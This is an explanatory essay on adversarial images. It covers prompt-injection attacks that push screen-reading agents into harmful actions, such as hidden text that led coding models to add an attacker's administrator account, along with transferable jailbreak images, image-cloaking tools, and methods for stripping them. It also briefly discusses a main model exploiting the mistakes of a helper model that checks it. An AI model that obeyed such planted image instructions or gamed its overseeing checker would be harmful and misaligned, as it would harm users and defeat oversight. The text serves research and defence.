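In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a Windows computer by looking at screenshots. The agents ran on the open Llama 3.2 Vision models, and the researchers had full access to the parameters. They placed an altered picture in the desktop background or in the first post of a social media feed, where it covered about a seventh of the screen. One version made the agent run a program that exhausted the computer's memory, and another made it open a pornographic website.

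A picture computed for one request and one screen always worked in that setting. It worked 31% to 100% of the time with other requests, but never when the rest of the screen had changed, for example when the desktop icons had moved. Pictures computed over many requests and screens worked 75% to 100% of the time on new requests and screens. When the researchers changed the software that labels the buttons and text on the screen for the agent, the rate ranged from 24% to 98%. In tests where an agent had to find its own way to the social media site, the attack worked 38% to 67% of the time once the agent got there, on screens it had not been computed for.

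One image worked at least 92% of the time on each of the three models it was computed for, but it failed on a fourth model from the same family.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that an attack that rarely succeeds could still do a lot of damage. If agents had hundreds of millions of users, an attack that worked on one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to an attacker who posts written instructions, and that attacker doesn't have to guess which model each agent uses.

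### Whether the attacks reach closed models

The most widely used assistants run on models whose parameters are secret, so an attacker has to compute an image against other models and rely on it transferring to the target. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether jailbreak images transfer among more than 40 open models. Each image jailbroke every model it was computed against, whether that was one model or eight at once, but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model.

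They then tested easier targets. Among models that started out identical and differed only in some of their training data, a picture computed on one raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model it was computed on scored 87.5%. Further training of a single model weakened the effect, until the picture raised the score only from about 30% to about 40%. Pictures computed on eight near-copies of a target worked almost perfectly, except on a target trained in two stages. An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a secret model.

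Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that transfer may have failed because there are so many possible pictures. A search can easily find one that exploits peculiarities of the eight models it is computed on, which a ninth model doesn't share. They say explicitly that they are not claiming transfer is impossible.

By 2026 a different kind of attack was transferring well between models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, to compute small changes to images, and never queried the models they were attacking. The changes were meant to make a model describe a scene the attacker chose instead of the one in the picture. This worked 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. An earlier method that used the same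 three CLIP models worked 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer model was no harder to fool. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which all three describe a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works.

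The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different goals. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, while the 2026 attacks only change how it describes a picture. Models that learn to connect pictures with words seem to represent pictures internally in similar ways. Nie and colleagues measured this similarity between CLIP and two open assistants and based their attack on it. A jailbreak also has to change how the language model behaves, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this depends heavily on how each system connects its vision encoder to its language model. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When GPT-4o described altered pictures for its own use, 38% of its descriptions contained the attacker's message, but only 19% of the attacks made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

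The headline rates also depend on what counts as success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that requires a similarity score of at least 0.9. On that test, its own attack succeeded in under 4% of cases on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about 12% on two Claude 4.6 models and 4% to 5% on two Gemini models. A different attack reached the 77% rate, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The low rates do suggest that the models' answers tend to resemble the attacker's scene without matching it closely. That could be enough for a seller who wants a plastic bag to pass for leather, but an attacker who wants an agent to email him a file needs every letter of his address to be right.

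Nie and colleagues also got unsafe pictures past content moderation. They found that giving a model more time to reason did not reliably weaken the attack and sometimes made it more effective. Someone uploading banned pictures does not need to control an agent and may only want a model to describe the pictures falsely.

### Perturbations, hidden text and plain text

News stories about "hidden" attacks in images cover very different methods. An optimised perturbation contains no words, and enlarging the picture and raising the contrast reveals only speckle. Hidden text consists of ordinary words that are too faint or distorted for people to notice, or that become legible only when software shrinks the picture. An attacker can also write an instruction in plain view and rely on nobody reading it.

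In July 2026 the security company DeepKeep announced InkJect, an attack that hides text in images. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add an information page to a website. The model also followed instructions in one of the project's pictures, which a person would not notice, and added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. The text was either white on white or skewed so that text-recognition software could not read it. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article about the same test, adds that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all obeyed both versions. According to DeepKeep, the models would have refused the same commands if they had been given as ordinary text.

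DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the claim, and neither article gives a success rate. Still, the claim is plausible because the attack only needs a model that reads text better than the filter in front of it. It doesn't require gradients or a substitute model.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates a true perturbation. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the small open model PaliGemma 2 answers "stop". After a slight change to the picture, it answers "go". Another change makes it answer "eject", an output that the designers of a driving system are unlikely to have planned for. The demonstration assumes full access to the model and a question that never changes. NVIDIA also tried a patch that an attacker might print as a sticker, but says it is probably too brittle to work on a real object.

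| Method | What the attacker needs | What a close look reveals | Results on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A public substitute model and computation | Speckle | Often changes the description (77% for Nie and colleagues), seldom the agent's actions (10% for Wu and colleagues) |
| Hidden text | A photo editor | The instruction | Four models obeyed, no rates given |
| Plain text | A keyboard | The instruction | 40% for Wu and colleagues, on GPT-4o |

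The plain-text figure dates from 2024, and developers have since worked on the problem. Wu and colleagues already thought GPT-4o resisted better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources. As plain instructions become less reliable, an attacker who wants a closed model to take a specific action will probably try hidden text next. Hidden text takes few resources to make, and the attacker can test it first on their own account. It should also work on many models, because developers want their models to read text well.

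A perturbation suits an attacker better than text when he wants the model to describe an image falsely, or when a filter extracts and checks every word in the image. It is also easier to deny, because faint speckle could come from a bad camera, whereas an instruction in white text to create an administrator account proves intent. If the agent is built on an open model, the attacker can compute the perturbation on that model or a closely related one, and the results of Seip and Hein suggest that this would work better than visible text.

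### What limits on an agent can achieve

An image cannot make an agent do something it has no permission to do. The agents that Aichberger and colleagues attacked could run any Python program, because the test environment allows it by default. Without this permission, the memory attack in that form would have failed. The agent could still have opened the wrong website, since it needs a browser for its ordinary work. Antipov recommends access rules, logs of the agent's actions and human confirmation of risky actions. A request to approve a new administrator would have revealed InkJect if the developer had read it.

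Wu and colleagues tested a defense for the GPT-4o agent with the captioner, in which a second model reviewed the agent's work and could reject it and have the agent try again. When the reviewer received a true description of the picture, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When it received the same false description as the agent, the rate rose to 36%, because the reviewer accepted more of the attacker's actions and rejected some correct ones. Instructing the agent to ignore suspicious content did not help.

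Another defence had GPT-4o describe each picture separately and overrule any text that contradicted its description. This stopped nearly all attacks that went through the captioner. But most of the pages had more than ten pictures, so the defence needed many extra calls to the model. An attacker could also target GPT-4o's descriptions, and Wu and colleagues calculate that such attacks might succeed up to 38% of the time.

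Aichberger and colleagues propose a checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, not the screen, so an altered picture cannot mislead it directly. If the user asked for an information page and the agent is about to create an administrator account, the checker can detect the mismatch regardless of its cause. This makes it useful against hidden and plain text as well as perturbations.

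Limiting the agent's permissions would not stop the seller in the mock shop. The user asked the agent to buy a bag, so buying the seller's bag matches the request and falls within those permissions. A spending limit caps the loss, and a confirmation screen will show a real product at its real price, which the user may well accept. To judge whether the agent chose well, the user would have to look at the other products, which they used an agent to avoid doing. A model that ignored small changes to images would help, although the seller could still write a flattering description.

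## Pictures altered by their owners to disrupt AI models

Artists have to show their work online to find customers, and other people may want to share holiday photographs, but they may not want strangers to train a model on their pictures. Software can alter each picture slightly before its owner posts it, so that people see nothing wrong but a model that trains on it learns something false. According to TU Darmstadt's June 2025 news release *Light in the darkness*, people had downloaded the two best-known tools for artists more than 8.8 million times. Owners have reason to keep the changes small, because a spoiled picture would hardly be worth posting.

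### Moving a picture towards the wrong target

Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built the three best-known tools. The first, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fawkes*, is for photographs of faces. A face-recognition model turns a photograph x into a list of numbers Φ(x), its features, which should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. Suppose a woman wants to share photographs of herself. Fawkes picks a stranger whose features are very unlike hers, takes a photograph z of that stranger, and looks for a change δ that will

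minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(z)‖ subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ ρ,

where d is a measure of visible difference, meant to follow human perception more closely than a pixel norm, and ρ is the budget.

The woman posts x + δ, and a model trained on it learns to link her name with features like the stranger's. When a street camera later records her real face, the model identifies her as someone else on file whose features are closer to her real ones. The stranger doesn't have to be on file, as long as someone with closer features is. This "cloak", as its developers call it, alters the pictures a model learns from, unlike patterned spectacles, which alter the picture it has to identify. In one test, the cloak worked 68% of the time when only two people were on file, and over 99% of the time when more than six were.

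The second tool, Glaze, protects an artist's style. A forger can train a public image generator to imitate an artist using about 20 of the artist's pictures, in less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found that face cloaks did little to prevent this, because an image generator's features also record objects, positions and colours, and a face cloak uses up its budget on those. Glaze therefore uses a generator to repaint the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, and takes the repainted version as z. Both versions show the same things in the same places, so the cloak mainly changes the features that carry style. The forger's model then learns a blend of the two styles.

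The third tool, Shan, Ding and colleagues' *Nightshade* (2023), targets companies that train general image generators on pictures from the web. For example, x might be a photograph of a dog with an accurate caption, and z a generated picture of a cat. A model trained on enough of these altered photographs draws a cat when someone asks for a dog. The developers hope this risk will persuade companies to respect owners' refusals.

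### The developers' results

To test Fawkes on commercial services, Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 cloaked photographs of a member of the team, then asked each service to identify the same person in 32 uncloaked ones. The table gives the share of these that the services failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak computed on an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
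| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The services kept their models secret, so the cloaks had to work against models other than the ones used to compute them. Cloaks computed on an ordinary model failed completely against Face++. The result for the stronger cloak is impressive, but it comes from a test on one person's face.

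The team behind Glaze surveyed 1,156 artists. About 93% of those who judged its effect on copies of an artist's style called the protection successful. The figure was 87% when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures. More than 92% were willing to post pictures with the standard cloak, which is barely perceptible. About a third would have accepted a perturbation budget four times as large, which makes the change obvious. Many already used watermarks or posted at low resolution to protect their work.

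Nightshade works because only a small share of training pictures show any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, only about 0.1% have captions that mention a dog. When Shan and colleagues updated public generators with 100,000 new pictures, about 100 altered ones were enough to corrupt the pictures they made of a concept. The damage spread to related words, so asking for a "puppy" or a "husky" instead of a "dog" didn't avoid it.

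Against a company that trains on far more pictures, 100 altered ones probably wouldn't be enough. When the team trained a model from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for the roughly 600,000 dog pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, corrupting "dog" would take about 12,000 altered pictures. One artist could hardly supply that many, but the people who downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days might, if enough of them chose the same word and the same false target.

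### Later models and old cloaks

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes after it had reached 500,000 downloads. On photographs of celebrities, the original version, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one model, the one Fawkes used to compute its cloaks. An April 2021 update targeted a newer model and defeated it every time. But the update failed against MagFace, a model published the month before, and against a version of CLIP that the researchers had trained further on faces.

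Anyone who builds a facial recognition model from other people's photographs can therefore defeat a cloak by waiting. When a better model comes out, they can apply it to photographs they collected years earlier, which the owners can no longer change. Switching to a better cloak doesn't restore protection. The updated Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted, but the rate was only 6% when half of a person's photographs carried the old cloak and half the new one.

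A tracker who doesn't want to wait can use the cloaking tool to train a model that recognises cloaked photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photographs of some celebrities through Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, and trained a model to recognise the people in both the cloaked and the original versions. An ordinary model had failed to recognise people with cloaked photographs 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people without them. The retrained model recognised cloaked users as reliably as it recognised the average person. The researchers also built a detector that identified cloaked photographs almost perfectly, and such a detector could draw attention to people who use cloaks.

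Even one uncloaked photograph online can greatly weaken the protection, because a system that identifies a new picture by finding the most similar one on file needs only one good match. Fawkes's developers reported over 80% protection when half the photographs were uncloaked, but only with the help of a second, made-up identity. Most people also have photographs online that predate cloaking tools, and a tracker can use those.

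### Why the order of moves matters

A cloak and an ordinary adversarial perturbation come from much the same calculation, yet one is much harder to use well than the other. Write L(f, δ) for how badly a model f does when someone has made the change δ. An attacker who wants to get past a finished filter moves second. The builder has already chosen f, and the attacker looks for the δ that makes L largest. With a cloak, the owner has already chosen δ, and the builder looks for the f that makes L smallest. If both sides play as well as they can, the results satisfy

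max over δ of min over f of L(f, δ) ≤ min over f of max over δ of L(f, δ).

The left side is the loss that the owner of a cloaked picture can achieve, and the right side is the loss that the attacker on a finished filter can achieve. The inequality always holds because, for any change δ₀ and any model f₀, the builder's best reply to δ₀ gives a loss of at most L(f₀, δ₀), since he could choose f₀. The attacker's best reply to f₀ gives a loss of at least L(f₀, δ₀), since he could choose δ₀.

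Suppose there are two models and two possible changes to a picture, and one change fools only the first model while the other fools only the second. An attacker who knows which model is in use always succeeds by picking the change that fools it. An owner who has to post the picture before the builder chooses a model always fails, because the builder then picks the model that the change doesn't fool.

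The owner would do better with one change that fooled both models, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could design a cloak to defeat every model they tested. But the posted picture stays the same as new models appear. The researchers also consider adding a secret random element to each person's cloak. This might stop a tracker from using the public tool to learn to ignore cloaks, but the tracker could still wait for a better model.

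The builder has an easier job here than in adversarial training, because the model only has to withstand changes that people have already made. The builder also doesn't have to give up accuracy on ordinary photographs, because he can run his most accurate model first and use a more resistant one only when the first finds no close match. In the researchers' tests, this combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

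### Cleaning protected artwork

Shan and colleagues argued that Glaze would withstand countermeasures better than face cloaks. A face-recognition model has to output a name, and the right name often still ranks first when a cloak is weakened. A generated picture can vary continuously, so even a weakened cloak may leave brushstrokes unlike the artist's. When they retrained a model to resist Glaze using Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' method, more than 88% of the artists surveyed still called the protection successful, partly because the retraining had spoiled the generated pictures.

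A forger can avoid this problem by cleaning the artwork before he trains on it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested this against Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). Their best method adds a little random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a public program trained on noisy pictures. The program removes the noise and much of the cloak. Glaze's developers had tried nearly the same method with compression instead of noise, and the cloak had still worked. Hönig's team found that the program magnifies the marks left by compression instead of removing them.

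The team then generated pictures in the styles of ten artists and showed them to paid online raters in pairs, with one picture from a model trained on cleaned artwork and one from a model trained on artwork that had never been cloaked. If cleaning had completely undone the protection, raters would have preferred the picture from the cleaned-artwork model half the time. The median preference rate across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. Without any cleaning, the rate for Glaze was 30%, whereas the developers' tests implied at most 10%. The researchers attribute the difference to small changes in how they trained the model, which artists cannot control.

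So the typical artist kept a little protection, and some artists kept much more than others. When the team took the best of four methods for each picture, raters preferred the forgeries to pictures generated from uncloaked artwork. That comparison favours the forger, who had four tries to the other side's one, but a real forger can try as often as he likes. The team also didn't use artists as raters, because most of the artists it approached were reluctant to join a study that showed the tools' limitations. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people's judgement matters too, since they may be the customers an artist could lose.

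Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against these specific methods. It can't protect pictures that artists treated with earlier versions and have already posted. The developers had told users from the start that future methods might defeat Glaze, and they presented it as partial protection while slower legal remedies take effect.

### Nightshade and the pictures a company leaves out

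Nightshade's developers argued that even if a company learned to detect altered pictures, it would leave them out of its training data, which is what the owners wanted. This argument is good as long as the company can detect the change but not remove it. A company with billions of pictures can do without a few thousand, but a forger who wants to imitate a particular artist needs that artist's work.

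In *LightShed* (2025), however, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues detected and removed the changes. They altered pictures with the public tools and trained a model on them to estimate what the tools had added, so that it could be subtracted from other pictures. The model detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones, whereas the filters that Nightshade's developers had tested for spotting individual altered pictures caught fewer than half. A single model could recognise pictures altered by several different tools. In an account published by the University of Cambridge, Foerster says that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent.

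A company may not need a specialised tool to defeat protective perturbations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary models, which take in a picture and return a new version of it, can do so. It warns that the threat to these protections may grow as the models improve.

### Protection without a second try

Someone who posts a cloaked picture usually can't inspect the model, find out whether the cloak worked, or recall the copies, whereas a website hiding its advertisements from an ad-blocker can test each page and change it if the trick stops working. At best the cloak delays use of the picture, and the value of the delay depends on how long the picture remains useful to whoever trains the model. A model trained on photographs of a 20-year-old can still recognise the same person at 30. Artists' styles change faster.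 More than 81% of the artists in the Glaze survey said that their style had changed over their careers, and half of these were less worried about theft of their old style. A Nightshade picture may need to go undetected only until a company's next training run, after which the company has to retrain or go back to an older model.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Of the surveyed artists who posted work online, 53% expected to post less or remove their work because of AI, and over half of these thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. Asking companies not to collect the pictures is free, but companies can ignore the request. Radiya-Dixit's and Hönig's teams both warn that a cloak can leave people worse off than no cloak if it persuades them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Radiya-Dixit's team sees legislation as the only hope for protecting people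 from face recognition.

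## Why researchers study small perturbations apart from security

Researchers can have reasons to study small perturbations even if nobody ever uses them to attack a model or cloak artwork. Gilmer and colleagues criticised only papers that claimed to improve security, not work with other aims, such as better accuracy on new data or a closer imitation of biology. In a footnote, Goodfellow called research on small perturbations a useful form of basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks.

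### A counterexample to claims of safety

Catherine Olsson, who had worked on adversarial examples at Google Brain, made a similar distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She argues that easily found errors refute any safety claim that depends on a classifier never making an obvious mistake. Suppose a company says that its warehouse robot can't run anyone over because its vision system never mistakes a person for a box. If the system labels a slightly altered photograph of a person "box", the claim is false, even if nobody would doctor a photograph to hurt a warehouse worker.

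The logic is sound, but any obvious mistake would be an equally valid counterexample, such as the dachshund in the hot-dog costume for "Not Hotdog". A mistake caused by a small perturbation is harder to dismiss. The company can't say the picture was ambiguous, because its system classified a nearly identical one correctly. It also can't call the error a rare accident, because a researcher can produce another from almost any photograph. The argument doesn't apply to a company that never made the claim, such as a carmaker that already plans for missing stop signs.

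Olsson also points out that a search for errors doesn't need a human attacker. It can happen whenever somebody tries many inputs and keeps the ones that perform best. Suppose software generates 100,000 advertisements, 10,000 of them lurid enough to break a website's rules, and the site's filter misses one in 1,000 of those, so about ten get through. If lurid ads attract the most clicks, the software will soon show mostly those ten, and it will have found the filter's mistakes even though nobody intended it to.

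*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the same worry about AI systems that train or check other AI systems. Many plans for controlling a powerful model rely on a "helper" model to train or check it, and the main model may have an incentive to exploit the helper's mistakes. But there is no reason to keep the changes small in either search. These examples give researchers a reason to study how models fail when something searches for their errors, but only an indirect reason to study a perturbation budget.

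### A toy problem with a known answer

To count a model's errors, a researcher needs the right answers, which normally means having someone label each new picture. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this in 2014 by making only small changes to pictures that already had labels. They argued that if the categories are well separated, a classifier should give the same answer when every pixel value has changed by less than the camera or file can record. The altered picture can therefore keep the original's label, and a computer can check millions of altered pictures without anyone labeling them. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 team meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to measure, and hoped that its solution would also work for other problems.

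The precision argument covers only changes much smaller than the budgets researchers use. Saving the image erases a change of less than half a step, but the usual budget allows eight steps. The 2014 paper gave a separate reason for its budget of 0.25 on MNIST. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range about 0.5 wide. Photographs aren't divided this way, and their budget of 8/255 depends on the observation that people still recognise the object.

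A measure closer to human perception would make the problem more realistic but harder to score. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that nobody can specify exactly when two pictures mean the same thing. A second network could judge this, but an attack might fool both networks. With a norm, researchers can sometimes prove, rather than only test, that no change within the size limit alters a model's answer to a given picture.

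An exact budget also makes claims easier to refute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) says that even a defence with no security purpose needs a stated limit on the attacker. A team that claims its model resists all reasonable attacks can call every successful attack unreasonable, but if it claims that the model resists every change up to 8/255, one successful attack within that limit disproves the claim.

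### Worst cases without an attacker

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons besides security for studying robustness. One is to find out how badly a system could behave in an unpredictable world. They imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, and it would take about 3 billion to have a 95% chance. A deliberate search for failures could find it much sooner. If a powerful search finds nothing, that is strong evidence that a failure won't happen by chance either.

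A successful search, however, shows little about how often the failure would happen by accident. The worst change easily fooled the linear classifier described earlier, but random changes of the same size would almost never have fooled it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, saw a similar difference with simulated weather. Fog or snow added to photographs at random hardly affected classifiers. When the researchers used gradients to choose the pattern, the classifiers made confident errors, and light snow chosen this way did more harm than heavy random snow. An engineer who wants to know how often a car's vision will fail in winter would learn more from photographs of real snow than from such a search.

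A failed search for adversarial perturbations is also evidence of robustness only to changes within the size limit searched. A network whose predictions stay the same under every change of up to 8/255 per pixel could still misclassify images taken in fog.

The other reason to study small perturbations is to measure how far models are from human abilities. On some tasks, classifiers are about as accurate as people on ordinary pictures, yet a small perturbation can make them do far worse than the least informed person. (People who see a picture only briefly also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.) Carlini and colleagues therefore regard robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy.

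Mangal and colleagues compare such a failure to a classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. No person would accept the ball as a reason, even if the classifier usually gets dogs right. A small perturbation means nothing to a person either, so if it changes the answer, the classifier must be relying on something a person would ignore. They doubt that more data and larger models alone will fix this, because ordinary training pictures contain hardly any such changes and the largest models still fail.

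Failing this test is good evidence against a model, but passing it proves much less. A classifier that recognizes dogs by the tennis ball in the picture could resist every change of eight brightness steps, because the ball is large and bright, and still call a cat with a tennis ball a dog.

### A warning about language models

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Carlini showed a picture of a tabby cat that a model had recognised with 88% confidence. After a change that people could hardly see, the model classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence. He said this doesn't matter, because nobody is going to turn cats into guacamole. He was worried because any five-year-old can tell the two apart, and researchers had made very limited progress despite writing about 9,000 papers in ten years.

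Carlini's audience worked on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of them wanted language models that would never explain how to build a bomb, however someone phrased the request. He thought this was harder than recognising cats and advised them to look for problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) develop the argument in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They identify four main differences between small perturbations and jailbreaks.

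| | Small changes to pictures | Jailbreaks of language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer, which nobody has defined exactly |
| What the attacker may do | Change each value by up to 8/255 | Write anything, and in some studies retrain the model |
| How researchers find strong attacks | They follow the gradient | People try ideas, and still do better than automatic searches |
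| How researchers score a defence | They count errors on a test set | They ask people or another model, which may misjudge the answer |

The last difference can make a worthless result look perfect. Suppose researchers use a language model to judge whether a chatbot's answers are harmful, and the defence runs the same model inside the chatbot to block any answer it flags. Every answer that reaches the user will then be counted as harmless, including harmful ones the model fails to flag.

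After the talk, someone asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since text has far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed that it might be, but said he could check a defence for images in two days and didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

Failure on the image problem predicts failure on jailbreaks only if the image problem is easier, and in some ways it isn't. The image attacker has the model's parameters and can test changes in private, whereas most users of a commercial chatbot have neither advantage. Carlini himself suggested that image researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem by giving the attacker so much. Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that jailbreaks are the simpler problem because a chatbot should never give instructions for a bomb, while a classifier must still recognise real guacamole. They reply that a user can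 split a dangerous request into questions that each look harmless.

The warning that defences are hard to evaluate seems stronger than the warning that they are hard to build. Researchers working on images had a fixed limit on perturbation size and an exact score, and they still published many defences that didn't work. Research on language models has a vague goal and an unreliable judge, so it will probably produce more of these mistaken claims, even if language models turn out to be easier to defend.

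### Whether resistance carries over to other changes

A toy problem is most useful if its solution also works elsewhere. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought that work on small perturbations had not produced such a solution. The best defences trained more or less directly on the measure later used to score them, and they did not seem to help against other attacks. Other researchers had already fooled the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with small changes measured by a different norm.

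Kang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They trained 48 networks on photographs in 100 ImageNet categories, each against one of eight kinds of attack at some strength, and then measured how well the networks resisted attacks they had not trained on. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, a network's score is

100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ Best(A, εₖ),

where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack and Best is the highest accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by training a standard network specially for that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that a network does as well as the specialists. The last column averages the scores for six attacks: fog, snow, striped noise, warping, changes to JPEG-compressed pictures, and changes limited by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes.

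| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems too harsh given the results in the top half of their table. Training against changes of a single brightness step more than doubled the average score and reduced clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Training at 4/255 tripled the score, closing about a third of the gap between an ordinary network and the specialist networks. The best ℓ2 network closed more than two-fifths of that gap.

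The bottom half supports them. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose by 17 points while the average for the other attacks fell by almost 5. These networks were learning to resist one kind of change at the expense of others. They also lost clean accuracy, which could explain some of the fall, but the best ℓ2 network lost nearly as much and still scored 50.7.

Two of the six attacks closely resemble those used in training, since one uses a different norm and the JPEG attack applies an ℓ∞ limit to the compressed image. Results also depend on the strength of the attack. One ℓ2-trained network appeared to resist gentle warping but failed under stronger warping. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which covers 32 attacks, likewise recommends testing a wide range of types and sizes before claiming that robustness transfers.

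Mangal and colleagues defend norm budgets as a minimum that any safe model should meet. Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. This must be true if the attacker can make every small change and some larger ones, because extra options can't weaken his best attack. But many attackers can't make every small change. The one who alters a road sign doesn't control the pixels, and the spammer on Facebook can't compute which changes would work. A model could therefore fail within the budget and still resist both attackers.

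The methods carried over to other kinds of change better than the trained networks did. Kang and colleagues made their fog and snow with the same kind of gradient search, applied to the settings of a weather simulator instead of to pixels. Researchers treat rotations similarly, by limiting the angle. Mangal and colleagues also cite work in which networks trained to resist small changes made better starting points for learning new tasks, or gave answers that people found easier to interpret. They don't say how large these benefits are, and they concede that the practical impact of research on provable defences is unclear.

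In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples improved accuracy even on unaltered images. Their MNIST network's error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. But on harder images, this training usually lowers accuracy, as the table shows.

### A contest without a perturbation budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture they liked. It made the model's task easier by asking it only to tell birds from bicycles and letting it decline to answer. To qualify, a model had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers would receive the whole model, and a single confident mistake would defeat it, provided that all the human judges agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird or a bicycle.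 Half the prize money would go to the first model that went undefeated for 90 days. The organisers hoped that a model that never made confident mistakes would be protected against accidents as well as attacks.

These rules meet the objection that real attackers don't keep to a norm, but they lose much of the toy problem's convenience. People have to look at every picture, so the organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team. The result is also a poor measure of gradual progress, because a model with one confident mistake and a model with a million would both lose, although the first might take longer to beat. The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed individual pixels and one that moved or rotated the picture, and expected that many models would pass it without being able to resist any other attack.

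### The charge that the problem is merely convenient

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a blog post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, suggests a less flattering reason for the subject's popularity. A researcher can define the problem in one short equation and work on it without knowing a particular industry, whereas someone who studies malware has to learn how programs work. The post adds that the results are fun to read because a tiny change leads a machine to make an absurd mistake.

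The survey mentioned earlier gives this some support, since it found that many papers used pixel norms out of habit. Still, a problem that is easy to state lets research groups compare results and catch each other's errors, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules encouraged follow-up work. Convenience is a good reason to start with a simple problem but a weaker reason to write thousands of papers about it, especially after solutions have begun to improve the score while making performance worse in other respects.

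Some readers also suspect that researchers claim a security motive because they think reviewers expect one. Gilmer and colleagues quote papers that call small perturbations a "major security concern" without describing an attacker who would use them. This omission makes the argument weak, but the researchers may still have believed it.

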